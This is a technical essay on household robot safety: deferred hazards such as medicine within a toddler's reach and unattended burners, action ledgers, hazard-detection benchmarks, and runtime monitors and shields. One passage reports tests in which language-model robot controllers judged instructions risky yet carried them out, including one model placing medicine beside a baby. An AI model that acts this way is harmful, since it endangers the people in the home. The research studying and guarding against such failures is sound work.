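In Chang and colleagues' simulated scenes, a medicine bottle counts as a hazard when it is within 10 cm of a baby who is lying down. That definition is reasonable for a baby who can't crawl, but a toddler can walk to the bottle, so its height matters more than its distance.

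Suppose the robot has to plan for a two-year-old boy. According to ROTEL's *Chapter Seven*, a textbook chapter on toddlers, boys reach about half their adult height by age two, so a boy who will grow to 176 cm is now about 88 cm tall. If his fingertips reach 15 cm above his head, an assumed figure, he can touch things 103 cm from the floor. To get at something on a worktop, he has to reach up to the edge and then in over the surface. A rough test is therefore

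$$z + d \le r + c,$$

where $z$ is the height of the surface, $d$ is the bottle's distance from the front edge, $r$ is the child's reach from the floor and $c$ is the height of whatever the child is standing on. The table assumes a chair seat at 45 cm and a worktop at 90 cm.

| Where the bottle is | $z + d$ | Child on the floor (103 cm) | Child on a chair (148 cm) | Child on the worktop (193 cm) |
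|---|---|---|---|---|
| worktop, 5 cm from the edge | 95 cm | in reach | in reach | in reach |
| worktop, 50 cm from the edge | 140 cm | out of reach | in reach | in reach |
| front of a shelf at 150 cm | 150 cm | out of reach | out of reach | in reach |
| front of a shelf at 185 cm | 185 cm | out of reach | out of reach | in reach |

The test is crude. Once the boy's shoulders are above the worktop, his reach depends more on the length of his arm than on this sum, but by then he can lean forward or climb up.

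Parents interviewed for *Approaches used by parents to keep their children safe at home* described pushing dangerous objects to the back of work surfaces. This may protect a two-year-old only while there is nothing to climb on. Safe Kids Worldwide (2018), a child-safety charity, reports that in about half of poisonings with over-the-counter medicines, the child had climbed on a chair, toy or other object to reach the medicine.

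A toddler can easily climb onto a chair. *Age, side height, and spindle shape of the crib* describes tests in which 144 children aged about one to three, all under 89 cm tall, tried to climb out of a crib. Many got over side rails 66 cm high. A crib may offer better handholds than a chair, but a chair seat is 21 cm lower than those rails, and the worktop is only 45 cm above the seat.

Researchers who study storage in homes use simpler thresholds. *First-Time Parents Are Not Well Enough Prepared* counts storage as unsafe if it is unlocked and below 150 cm, and *Unsafe storage of household medicines*, a Brazilian study, uses the eye level of an average adult. A shelf at 150 cm is 2 cm beyond the reach of the boy on the chair, but a child of almost four who is 100 cm tall and has the same 15 cm of extra reach could touch things at 160 cm from the same chair.

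The robot should therefore plan for the tallest young child it is likely to meet. Children aged one to three accounted for 84% of US emergency visits for medicine poisoning among under-sixes in 2017 (Safe Kids Worldwide, *Medicine Safety*), and a review of children's climbing by NAHB Research Center (2007) considers those aged 18 months to four years the most vulnerable. To estimate reach, a designer could replace the assumed 15 cm with measurements such as those in *Anthropometry of Infants, Children and Youths to Age 18* (Snyder, Schneider and Owings), although these are about fifty years old. A child who can get onto the worktop can reach every shelf listed in the table, so a locked cabinet is safer than any of them.

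Because $c$ depends on the furniture, a robot can put a bottle within reach without touching it. If the robot mops the kitchen and sets a chair down beside the worktop, a child can reach the medicine at the back. Children also drag chairs about, so a cautious designer would assume that every movable chair in the room is already in the worst place. The same calculation applies to furniture left beside a pool fence. CPSC's *Safety Barrier Guidelines for Residential Pools* sets a minimum height of 122 cm, and a 45 cm garden chair leaves only 77 cm of that to climb.

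### A ledger of the robot's own actions

A robot can find deferred hazards by keeping a ledger of everything it has switched on, opened, moved or spilled. Each entry stays open until the robot has evidence that the item has been dealt with. In the soup example, the robot would enter the burner at 18:02 and the wet floor at 18:08. At 18:10, before marking the task complete, it would find both entries still open. It would not need to look at the stove or recognise that a lit burner is dangerous.

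A ledger also avoids most arguments about what residents left out on purpose, because it records only the robot's own actions, but it has several gaps.

When the robot's elbow knocks a bottle off a shelf, there is no command for the robot to record. It could watch its arm for such accidents, but they are brief. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot unsafe robot actions in video, found that detection was best at about five frames a second. At lower rates the models missed short-lived hazards, and at higher rates the extra frames added noise. Chang and colleagues had to check for collisions at every small step of the physics simulation, because a closing door could hit someone and bounce them away between the usual checks.

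The robot's action may also have failed. If a worn gripper slips on the knob, a ledger that closes the entry when the robot issues the "turn off" command will wrongly show the burner as off. The entry should close only when a sensor or camera confirms that the burner is off.

A robot may record an action correctly in its ledger and still miss the danger. If it moves a grandmother's handbag from a coat hook to a low chair, it records "moved bag", which looks harmless. Yet Safe Kids Worldwide's *An In-Depth Look at Keeping Young Children Safe Around Medicine* (2013) reports that children found the medicine in a purse, bag or wallet in 20% of emergency visits, compared with 6% for a cabinet or drawer. These percentages are unreliable because records gave the location in only 14% of cases, but a robot that moves handbags still needs a rule about them.

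Other people's actions are a smaller problem. If the resident has already turned the burner off, the robot makes an unnecessary trip to the stove. If the resident relights it after the robot has closed the ledger entry, the new flame isn't recorded, but by the definition used here it isn't the robot's deferred hazard.

Ordinary software should keep the ledger, not the language model that plans the task. *SafetyALFRED* describes a model that put a potato in the refrigerator to cool, took it out, and then tried to put it in again instead of closing the refrigerator door, even though it had the list of its past actions.

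### Inspecting the room before leaving

Alternatively, the robot can look around the room before it leaves. This can reveal the bottle it knocked over and a burner that somebody relit. The robot must bring each hazard into view and recognise it, and two studies using the same simulator, VirtualHome, suggest that much depends on bringing the hazard into view.

Mullen and colleagues' SafetyDetect dataset has 1,000 scenes in seven simulated homes, each with up to five hazards from 13 classes, including lit stoves, spills, open front doors and medicines within a child's reach. The simulator supplied a scene graph, which is a complete list of objects and the relations between them. The team turned this into short phrases, such as "medication in the living room on the floor", and asked the language model GPT-4 to sort each one into normal, unsafe, unsanitary or unsafe for children. This method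 found 96% of the hazards. It found only 12.4% when given a plain list of objects instead of the graph, because the list doesn't show where anything is.

The team then tried the method on a real wheeled robot that built its own scene graph from camera images. In 20 trials in one sparsely furnished room, with one to three hazards each, it found 89.1% of the hazards. It often missed spills, which is a problem for a robot that mops. The same image-based method found 82.1% in the simulator, partly because the robot's route didn't give it good views of the hazards. The real-robot trials didn't include the clutter, hidden objects and additional rooms of an ordinary home.

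*HOMESAFEBENCH* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark with a similar name, has the model search the room for hazards. It contains 12,900 inspection tasks in 12 simulated rooms, with fire, electric shock, falling-object, trip and child-safety hazards. At each of ten turns, the model receives a first-person image, reports any hazards in it and chooses a movement, such as walking forward or turning.

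Each model was scored on recall, the share of hazards it reported, and precision, the share of its reports that were correct. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. Gemma3-12B had the highest F1 score of the seven models, 10.23%, with a recall of 13.57%. People who inspected 100 of the scenes had an F1 score of 75.36% and missed about three hazards in ten.

The models failed to bring many hazards into view and failed to recognise many of those they did. GPT-4o brought half of the hazards into view, and the other six models brought between 34% and 41%. But GPT-4o reported only about 6% of all hazards, or roughly one in eight of those it had brought into view. Allowing the models 30 turns helped little, as each additional block of five turns revealed fewer new hazards and precision fell.

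Hidden objects explain part of the difficulty. Gemma's recall fell from 13.57% to 3.41% when its viewpoint was fixed in a corner and rotated to cover the whole room. Distant objects were blurred, and nearer ones blocked the view. A robot therefore can't inspect a kitchen adequately by stopping in the doorway and turning its head.

All seven models are now old, so 10% is a poor guide to what a current model would score. The gap between the two studies is more informative, because GPT-4 did well when given a complete description of the home, while GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, did badly when it had to find things for itself.

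| What happened | Ledger | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| the robot left a burner lit | finds it | finds it if the flame or knob is in view |
| the robot's elbow knocked a bottle behind the bin | misses it, unless the robot felt or saw the knock | finds it only by looking behind the bin |
| the robot shut a gate that did not latch | misses it if the command closed the entry | finds it only by testing the latch |
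| the robot put a chair beside the worktop | has an entry, but no sign of danger | finds it if the robot works out what a child could reach |
| the resident relit the burner while the robot was washing up | misses it | finds it |
| the resident left a simmering pot after the robot had gone | finds it if the entry stayed open and the robot can check who is there | misses it |

A robot could combine the two by taking pictures of the room before and after each task. Mullen and colleagues rejected a similar idea, comparing the home with a clean baseline, because it is hard to record a real home in perfect order and because many changes are harmless. A robot looking only for its own leftovers avoids the first problem because it can compare the room with its state before the task, however messy. The knocked bottle would show up as a change with no matching ledger entry, while a knife that had been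 on the counter all day would not show up. Many changes would still be harmless, though, and if the resident is also in the kitchen, the robot may not be able to tell which changes it made.

### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

A robot may recognise a hazard when asked about it and still do nothing. *SafetyALFRED* measures this gap with two copies of the same model. One copy judges whether a kitchen scene contains a hazard. The other plans a chore one action at a time, and if a hazard is present, its next action should be to remove it. The planner always receives the correct history of actions so far, so its earlier mistakes can't affect its later choices.

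Given a text description of the objects and their states, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 11 models, identified 92.5% of hazards when acting as a judge but dealt with only 60.1% when acting as a planner. With images alone, it identified 52.5% and dealt with 33.1%. The gap was clearest for lit burners, where the model, working from images, identified every one when asked but turned the burner off in only 29.4% of cases. The researchers tested this model on only 100 examples to save money, so the burner figure rests on few scenes. The gap also appeared in the open models, which they tested more fully. Qwen 3 VL 32B, for example, identified 57.2% of hazards from text and dealt with 19.7%.

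Newer models can also recognize that an instruction is risky and still cause harm by carrying it out. Chang and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, on instructions that would cause harm if the robot carried them out. When asked directly, ten models judged more than 87% of the instructions risky. When the same models controlled the robot, harm occurred in 37.4% of episodes.

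The worst category was poisoning, at 61.1%. These scenes resemble the bottle example: the robot's task is to put a closed medicine bottle or cleaner beside food or within reach of a baby or kitten. Nobody gets hurt during the task, and the models mentioned the hazard in only 7.8% of these episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 carefully kept the arm from hitting a baby but created a deferred hazard by placing medicine next to the baby.

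If models do better when asked about hazards, a designer can build the question into the system. *SafetyALFRED* tested this by passing the judge's findings to the planner before each action. For Qwen 3 VL 32B, the overall share of hazards it dealt with rose from 19.7% to 32.5%. The share rose from 0.7% to 71.1% for metal or flammable objects in a microwave, but fell from 71.2% to 43.7% for lit burners. Even with a judge's advice, a robot therefore still needs a ledger entry that stays open until the burner is off.

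### False alarms

A robot could find every hazard by flagging everything, but a resident would then receive false warnings along with the true ones. Nearly all the models in *SafetyALFRED* reported a hazard more than half the time in scenes where the researchers had added none. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 94.2% of hazard-free turns from images and 87.1% with text. For its high recognition score, the model also had to describe the inserted hazard, so always answering yes does not fully explain that score.

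Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HomeGuard*, trained a model to reduce false alarms. Given an instruction and a picture of a room, the model first draws boxes round the objects it will handle and anything nearby that could make the task dangerous, then judges the risk. Many of its training examples were pairs of pictures with the same instruction. In one pair, for example, the instruction was to heat food in a microwave, and the container was metal in one picture and ceramic in the other.

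The team tested it on 512 unsafe and 272 safe scenes, made by editing photographs of real rooms.

| Model | Unsafe scenes flagged | Unsafe scenes with the right danger named | Safe scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.04% | 39.41% | 55.15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.45% | 60.98% | 25.23% |
| HomeGuard-8B | 90.98% | 74.90% | 13.14% |

The three models flagged nearly the same share of unsafe scenes, so the first column doesn't show how they differ. GPT-4o-mini often flagged an unsafe scene for the wrong reason, and it flagged more than half of the safe ones. Rewarding accurate boxes during training seems to reduce false alarms. A smaller version trained without that reward still flagged 90.98% of unsafe scenes, but its false alarms rose from 21.96% to 42.35%.

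Even a 13% false-alarm rate is high for daily use. Suppose a robot does ten chores a day and one chore a week is truly dangerous. If HomeGuard-8B performed at home as it did in the test, it would have about a 90% chance of catching the dangerous chore, and it would raise about nine false alarms that week. After that many false alarms, a resident may well dismiss a real warning. HomeGuard also judges a single 2D image before the robot acts, so it would need adapting to check what the robot has left behind. It can also miss objects hidden from the camera.

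Whether an alarm is false can depend on the household. Mullen and colleagues therefore used a second score that subtracts reports the household wouldn't want, such as a knife on the counter where no children live. This lowered GPT-4's score from 96.0% to 90.5%, and the score of FLAN-T5-Large, a smaller model, from 81.3% to 51.2%. The team couldn't reliably count ordinary false alarms because the simulated homes already contained odd arrangements that the model kept reporting.

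If the robot acts on a false alarm, it may undo something that a resident did on purpose. In *Medication Use and Storage, and Their Potential Risks in US Households*, 37.1% of the medicines were on open counters. A robot that cleared away every medicine in sight would move all of these, including any tablets that someone keeps beside the kettle as a reminder. One parent in *Approaches used by parents to keep their children safe at home* had left cold and flu medicine out of its usual place because the family was using it regularly.

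Those parents may have been wrong to leave the medicine there. Safe Kids Worldwide notes that children can quickly get into medicine left out between doses, even in homes that normally store it safely. Even when a robot correctly identifies the danger, it can still be wrong to move the medicine without telling anyone.

### Asking, telling or acting

A robot that finds a possible hazard can ask the resident what to do, report the hazard to them, or deal with it itself. None of these studies compared the three responses in homes. Mullen and colleagues interviewed ten people aged 24 to 60 about what they would want a patrolling robot to detect, but the interviews do not establish how the robot should respond. The choice has to be based mainly on who caused the hazard, how quickly it can hurt someone and how serious a mistake would be.

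Acting without asking makes most sense when the robot created the hazard itself. If it took drain cleaner out of a locked cabinet, putting it back returns it to where the residents chose to keep it. Waiting for a reply is also too risky if there is a toddler in the home. According to Safe Kids Worldwide, parents whose child has gone to the emergency room for medicine poisoning often say that they had only turned their back for a minute.

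Asking is better when someone may want things left as they are. If a resident says that the tablets stay beside the kettle, the robot shouldn't ask again every evening. It should ask again when circumstances change, for example before a grandchild's visit.

The robot also needs to know what to do if nobody answers. It should turn off a lit burner before the deadline, because turning it off by mistake spoils a pot of stock, whereas leaving it on could start a fire. Moving the tablets could cause someone to miss a dose, so if no child is present or expected in the home, the robot should leave them and tell the resident. If a toddler is in the kitchen, it should put the tablets out of reach at once and tell the resident where they are.

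## Can a monitor or shield make the robot discharge its obligations in time?

A robot can detect a lit burner, store a rule that it must deal with the burner within ten minutes, and still spend those ten minutes folding towels. Designers can add two kinds of program to prevent this. A monitor checks the trace and reports whether the robot has met a requirement, broken it, or done neither yet. A shield sits between the planner and the robot and blocks or replaces actions that would break the requirement. Both rely on correct predicates, so neither helps if a camera wrongly reports that the burner is off.

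### A monitor's three verdicts

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) describes monitors that give one of three verdicts on a trace so far. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. On the soup evening, a monitor for $\mathbf{F}\,\text{served}$ would return "true" at 18:10, because nothing later could undo the serving.

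A monitor for "if on, then eventually off" can never reach a verdict, because someone could always turn the burner off later, or light it again and leave it on. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) makes this argument for requests and acknowledgements, and concludes that no run-time monitor will ever be useful for such a property.

With a deadline, a monitor can also reach the verdict "false". *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) contrasts the unbounded rule with "whenever a is observed, b should be observed within 30 time units", which a monitor can reject once 30 units have passed after a without b. For the pan of milk in the earlier example, the verdict on the ten-minute rule becomes "false" at minute 14. It could never have become "true", because the rule begins with "always" and somebody may light the burner again.

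*Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) recommends checking that a monitor can reach a conclusive verdict on a property before building one. It also introduces a stricter check of whether such a verdict is possible within a given number of steps. An algorithm can perform the stricter check for one class of deterministic timed automata, in which each input leads to exactly one next state, but not for nondeterministic ones.

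Even a rule that passes these checks gives the robot little guidance while there is time to act. The monitor's verdict is "inconclusive" both when the burner has been off all day and when it has been on unattended for nine minutes. A finer scheme splits "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", which separates these two cases but still doesn't show how many minutes the robot has left.

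### Counting down to the deadline

An automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them. For the ten-minute burner rule, it needs an idle state (no obligation is open), ten waiting states, and a violated state. In $\text{wait}(i)$, the robot has $i$ more minutes to deal with the burner. Each minute, the automaton reads the condition of the kitchen and makes one move.

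| State | Burner at this minute | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| idle | off or attended | idle |
| idle | on and unattended | wait(10) |
| wait(*i*) | off or attended | idle |
| wait(*i*), with *i* above 1 | on and unattended | wait(*i* − 1) |
| wait(1) | on and unattended | violated |
| violated | anything | violated |

In the milk example, the automaton stays idle until the robot leaves the kitchen at minute 4, and then moves to wait(10). It is in wait(9) at minute 5, wait(2) when the task ends at minute 12, and wait(1) at minute 13. At minute 14 it moves to violated. If the robot had turned the burner off at minute 13, the automaton would have returned to idle.

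One countdown is enough for all the triggers from one burner, because the oldest trigger has the earliest deadline and turning the burner off discharges all its open obligations. A second burner needs its own countdown, because turning off the first leaves the second's obligations open.

The automaton needs $d + 2$ states for a deadline of $d$ minutes. If the deadline is zero, as it is for the bottle within a child's reach, only the idle and violated states remain, and the automaton checks an invariant.

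*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a countdown of this kind to check traffic rules for a simulated self-driving car. One rule gives the car 100 steps of a tenth of a second each to start moving once the light is green and the road is clear. The automaton has an extra state, wait(0), so it reports a violation one step after the deadline. That delay is a tenth of a second on the road, but with one-minute steps it would allow an eleventh minute at the stove. A designer who copies this design should leave that state out.

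The violated state has no exit, which suits a test that only has to record a failure, but a working robot still has to turn off the burner after a violation. For use on the robot, a designer can replace "violated" with a "late" state, in which the fallback rule applies until the burner is off or somebody has taken responsibility for it.

### From a countdown to a shield

Suppose the countdown is at wait(2) and the robot is three minutes from the stove. The monitor's verdict is still inconclusive, even though the robot can no longer meet the deadline. A shield has to keep the robot out of that position.

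*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for computer hardware. In one example, a shield monitors the output of a traffic-light controller too complex to verify in full, and corrects it if both roads are about to get a green light. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to agents that learn by trial and error, such as a simulated robot or car.

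Both works treat safety as a game between the system and its environment. In the kitchen, the environment is everything the robot doesn't control, including the resident and the doors. At each step the environment makes a move, such as the resident leaving the room, and then the robot chooses an action. The robot loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state, such as one where a countdown has run out.

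The designer computes in advance the states from which the robot can always avoid losing. Call the set of safe states $W_0$. The next set keeps only those states from which the robot can stay in the previous set whatever the environment does:

$$W_{n+1} = \{\, g \in W_n : \text{for every move } \ell \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } \delta(g,\ell,a) \in W_n \,\}$$

Here $\delta(g,\ell,a)$ is the state that follows $g$ when the environment makes move $\ell$ and the robot takes action $a$. The designer repeats the step until it removes no more states. The remaining set, $W$, is called the winning region. While the robot works, the shield permits exactly those actions that lead to a state in $W$.

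For a single burner, the winning region contains the states in which $r \le i$, where $i$ is the minutes left on the countdown and $r$ is the minutes the robot needs to reach the knob and turn it. The calculation immediately removes the state with $i = 1$ and $r = 2$, because the burner will still be on when the countdown ends. It next removes the state with $i = 2$ and $r = 3$, because the robot's best move leads to the state just removed. A robot that stays three minutes away can follow any plan until the countdown reaches 3, when it must head for the knob.

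Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. Bloem and colleagues likewise design their shield to act when a system leaves the winning region, before it reaches an unsafe state. In hardware, a correction takes effect within the same step. A robot in the garden can't turn off a burner that quickly, so a household shield has to include travel times in its model.

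A shield can act before or after the planner chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the planner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the planner choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. The post-posed version is easier to add to an existing language-model planner because it works with a planner that is already trained and needs no information about the shield. The planner should still receive a record of any replaced action, or it will continue planning as if the robot were carrying out the original one.

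In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot in a small grid world had to visit coloured squares in order, without crashing or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The bomb rule sets a short deadline, like a rule that a robot may leave a burner unattended for only two minutes. Computing the shield took two seconds, and only the unshielded robots were penalised for breaking the rules. The other tests involved a simulated car, a submarine game and a water tank, all with far fewer objects than a kitchen and reliable information about each one.

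The guarantee also depends on the model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the main downside of their approach. If the model allows three minutes for the trip to the stove and a laundry basket blocks the hall for five, the shield may send the robot too late. If the model allows the hall to be blocked indefinitely, the robot's return can never be guaranteed, so the shield will never let it light a burner and leave the room. A designer has to choose an assumption between these extremes, such as "no obstacle blocks the hall for more than two minutes", and the guarantee holds only while that assumption is true.

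Both groups also designed their shields to interfere as little as possible. That is sensible when each correction makes the system worse at its job, but it means the shield forces the robot to act only at the last possible moment. A resident would rather have the burner off at minute 4 than at minute 14. The planner should therefore use the ledger of open obligations to have the robot turn the burner off before it leaves the room, with the shield as a backstop.

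### Two deadlines and one robot

A shield that checks each obligation separately can let the robot miss a deadline. Suppose that at minute 0 the robot has to clean up a spill on the stairs by minute 8 and turn off a burner by minute 10. Cleaning the stairs takes six minutes and turning off the burner takes three, including travel. The robot can't do both at once.

| Order and start | Stairs clean (due at 8) | Burner off (due at 10) | Result |
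|---|---|---|---|
| stairs first, starting at minute 0 | 6 | 9 | both in time |
| stairs first, starting at minute 1 | 7 | 10 | both in time |
| stairs first, starting at minute 2 | 8 | 11 | burner one minute late |
| burner first, starting at minute 0 | 9 | 3 | stairs one minute late |

The robot can meet both deadlines only if it does the stairs first and starts by minute 1. A shield for the stairs alone would let it wait until minute 2, and one for the burner alone until minute 7. With both shields running separately, the planner could fold towels until minute 2 without breaking either shield's limit, but by then the robot can no longer meet both deadlines.

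There is a general test for such cases. Put the open jobs in order of their deadlines, $d_1 \le d_2 \le \dots$, and let $c_j$ be the time that job $j$ takes. If the robot starts at minute $s$ and works without a break, it meets every deadline when

$$s + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_k \le d_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

This gives $s + 6 \le 8$ for the stairs and the stricter condition $s + 6 + 3 \le 10$ for the burner. When all the jobs are ready to start and their durations don't depend on the order, no other order can succeed if this one fails. In a real house, the time a job takes depends on where the robot has just been, so a designer should use the longest plausible times or have the shield compare different orders.

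If the robot is already at minute 2, the shield has to choose which rule to break. Cleaning the stairs first leaves the burner on for one extra minute. Turning the burner off first delays the clean stairs until minute 11, three minutes late. The longer delay can be safer. If the pan contains hot oil, the robot should turn the burner off first and call out a warning about the stairs on its way.

Tumova and colleagues describe several ways to proceed when no strategy satisfies every requirement. A designer can revise the requirements, look for the strategy that violates them least, add assumptions about the environment, or give the robot new abilities. In this example, the new ability could be a remote switch for the stove. If the robot could turn the burner off from the stairs, it would have until minute 2 to start cleaning.

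### Obligations the robot should not open

A robot can get into trouble through actions that are harmless when it takes them, so blocking dangerous actions is not enough. For example, lighting a burner is safe while the robot stands beside it, but the lit burner becomes dangerous later if the robot can't stay and can't get back.

A shield can block an action whose harm would come later, as Alshiekh and colleagues showed with a water tank. The tank holds 100 litres, and up to two litres flow in each second while the valve is open. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. Opening it at 95 litres does no immediate harm, but the tank could overflow before the controller is allowed to close it. The shield therefore prevents the controller from opening the valve when the water level is above 93 litres.

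A household shield can use the test for several deadlines in the same way. Suppose the robot still has to deal with the stairs and the burner at minute 0, and the resident asks it to switch on an iron and leave it to heat. The iron has to be off or attended by minute 9, and going back to it takes two minutes. In deadline order, the robot would finish the stairs at minute 6, the iron at minute 8 and the burner at minute 11, a minute late. The shield should therefore not let the robot switch on the iron yet. The robot could offer to switch it on after minute 9, when it has dealt with the stairs and the burner, or ask the resident to watch one of the appliances.

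The battery needs the same treatment as the clock. The submarine in the tests by Alshiekh and colleagues has to surface before it runs out of oxygen, so the shield takes account of its depth and remaining supply. For a household robot, let $b$ be the minutes of work left in the battery, $c$ the minutes that the next action takes, and $e_j$ the minutes needed to discharge each obligation that will be open afterwards. The shield should permit the action only if

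$$b \ge c + e_1 + e_2 + \dots$$

In one version of the soup evening, the battery ran out at 18:06, four minutes after the robot lit the burner. The robot needed about seven minutes of charge, six to heat the pan and about one to turn the knob. A shield whose model included the battery level would have stopped the robot from lighting the burner. The MIRAS walking frame similarly reserves charge for sitting down.

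Recharging doesn't always let the robot meet its deadlines. Suppose the robot needs nine minutes of charge to deal with both the stairs and the burner, but has only eight. It can clean the stairs by minute 6 and then dock. Even if six minutes on the charger gave it an hour of running time, as 1X reports for NEO, it would leave the dock at minute 12, two minutes after the burner's deadline. It has to ask someone else to deal with the burner, preferably at minute 0, when that person still has ten minutes to respond.

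Other people can create obligations that the shield cannot block. A resident minding a pot of stock can walk out at any moment, which starts the ten-minute countdown. In the game, this is a move by the environment. To stay in the winning region, the robot has to remain within ten minutes of the knob, with enough charge to get there, while the burner is lit. During a three-hour simmer, it can't take a job that would drain its battery or keep it at the far end of the garden. The designer can lift this restriction if the stove has its own timer.

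### The cost of keeping exact time

A shield for several obligations has to consider every combination of their countdowns. If three obligations each have a ten-minute deadline and the shield counts seconds, each countdown has 600 values. The combinations number

$$600^3 = 216{,}000{,}000,$$

before the designer has included the robot's position, its battery or the layout of the home. If the shield counts in steps of one minute, each countdown has ten values, and there are $10^3 = 1{,}000$ combinations.

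With the coarser clock, the designer has to round each deadline down and each job's duration up to be safe, and so can lose almost a minute on each. Minutes are accurate enough for stock but too coarse for hot oil. The bottle's deadline is zero, so it needs no countdown.

Bloem and colleagues measured how automaton size and computing time grow with the deadline. Their tool could enforce only safety properties, so they put a time limit on every "eventually". For the simplest formula, "eventually $p$", a limit of 256 steps produced an automaton with 259 states and took 33 seconds. Another formula requires that once $q$ has happened, $p$ must happen before $r$ does. Raising its limit from 12 steps to 16 increased the computing time from 5.4 to 377 seconds, although the automaton grew only from 14 states to 18. The times come from a prototype on a 2015 laptop, so the exact figures matter less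 than the steep rise, which shows that computing time can't be predicted from the number of states alone.

More recent methods reduce the work. Timed automata measure time with clocks, so a designer doesn't need a separate state for every second. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) extended shields to timed systems of this kind. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TEMPESTPY, a software library that can make the model much smaller by leaving out features irrelevant to safety. It computes the shield offline and applies it while the agent runs, either before or after the agent chooses an action.

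TEMPESTPY also lets the user set a probability threshold for safety and the number of steps the shield looks ahead. A threshold suits a home, where a designer can't rule out blocked hallways but may be able to estimate how often they occur. The shield should look at least as far ahead as the longest deadline. Suppose it looks only five minutes ahead, and the robot is seven minutes from the stove with seven minutes left on the countdown. The violation is still too far off to detect. Two minutes later the shield can detect it, but the robot can no longer get back in time.

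Researchers are also developing shields for a wider range of requirements. *Follow the STARs* (2025) covers shields that can change while the system is running. It notes that designers who build a requirement into the controller itself must recompute the controller whenever the objectives or conditions change. In a home, that could happen every time a grandchild comes to stay. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers shields that also preserve liveness, so that a safe robot still gets its work done.

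Another difficulty is that a robot upstairs may be relying on a picture of the stove from two minutes ago. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) constructs shields that allow for delayed observations, but leaves combining them with timed automata as possible future work. A household shield would need both, because the burner has a deadline and the robot's information about it is often out of date. Until the two are combined, a designer can subtract the longest likely delay from each deadline.

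### The Care-O-bot and the open refrigerator

*The fridge door is open* (Dixon, Webster and colleagues, 2014) shows how an obligation can go unmet when a real household robot has other jobs to do. The study examined the rules that controlled Care-O-bot, a wheeled robot with one arm, in an ordinary suburban house near Hatfield in England. The University of Hertfordshire had fitted the house with sensors, including one on the refrigerator door.

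The fridge door rule applies when the door has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot hasn't yet alerted the user, which it tracks with a stored flag. The robot turns its light yellow, drives to the living room and turns its light white. It announces "The fridge door is open!", clears its goals of going to the charger, table or sofa, and lets the user choose on its screen whether to send it to the kitchen or have it wait. It then sets the flag to record the alert.

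Care-O-bot can run only one behaviour at a time. Each behaviour has a fixed priority from 0 to 90, and the robot runs the highest-priority one whose conditions hold. Some behaviours stop if a higher-priority one becomes possible, while others always finish.

| Behaviour | Priority | Can a more important behaviour interrupt it? |
|---|---|---|
| reset the 5 p.m. medicine reminder | 90 | no |
| check the doorbell | 80 | no |
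| remind the user about the refrigerator door | 80 | no |
| answer the doorbell | 70 | no |
| announce that the refrigerator door is open | 60 | no |
| remind the user to take the 5 p.m. medicine | 50 | yes |
| go to the kitchen, sofa or table | 40 | yes |

The team translated the rules by hand into a model for NuSMV, a model checker. NuSMV explores every possible path through the model, so it can find rare failures that a trial in the house might miss. The model had 130,593 reachable states, and each property took between 6 and 13 seconds to check.

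They first checked whether the robot always goes to the living room and later makes the announcement when a door is open and the user has not been alerted. It does not, because a more important behaviour, such as answering the doorbell, may run instead. The formula would also fail in a harmless case, where somebody shuts the door before the robot makes the announcement. They then added the condition that the robot had already scheduled the announcement. The formula held with that condition, because nothing can interrupt the announcement once the robot has selected it.

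A guarantee that begins when the robot schedules a job is much weaker than one that begins when the hazard appears. The priorities never change, so the robot still answers the doorbell before closing a refrigerator door that has been open for an hour. Deadlines would let it answer the doorbell first if it had time to spare, and otherwise close the refrigerator first.

The announcement is also guaranteed only to happen "eventually". To keep the model small, the team left out delays of 60 seconds or less, including the 30 seconds in the rule. They note that more detailed timing is possible but would make the models larger and the checks longer.

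The choice of environment affected the results even more. *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study of the same robot and house, proved that if the user told Care-O-bot to go to the kitchen, it would eventually go. The model had at least 652,573 states, but only the person was unpredictable, and the doorbell never rang. When Dixon and colleagues let the sensors change at any time, the same property failed. It failed even when the robot had already scheduled the trip, because a more important behaviour could interrupt it on the way.

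Even a successful announcement may not get the door closed. The robot sets its flag as soon as it has spoken, so the rule no longer applies, even if the door is still open and nobody was in the living room to hear. If a user does hear and sends the robot to the kitchen, the robot may never arrive. The separate reminder behaviour, which has a priority of 80, may catch some of these cases, but the paper does not set out its rules.

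The hazard depends on the state of the door, but the flag records only what the robot has done. When the two don't match, a refrigerator left open may spoil some milk, while a burner left on could start a fire.

### Predicting a violation instead of ruling it out

Wang and colleagues built ProbGuard, a monitor that estimates how likely a violation is and intervenes if the risk is too high. Their introductory example is a household robot told to prepare dinner while the user answers the phone. The robot puts water on to boil, then receives another request, such as fetching a package from the porch. It must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

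They write the rule as

$$\mathbf{AG}\,\neg(\text{stove\_on} \land \neg\text{agent\_in\_kitchen} \land \text{elapsed} \ge T),$$

where $\mathbf{A}$ means "on every possible path" and $T$ is the time limit. Like the burner rule with a timer in its state, this rule is an invariant, because the elapsed time is part of the state.

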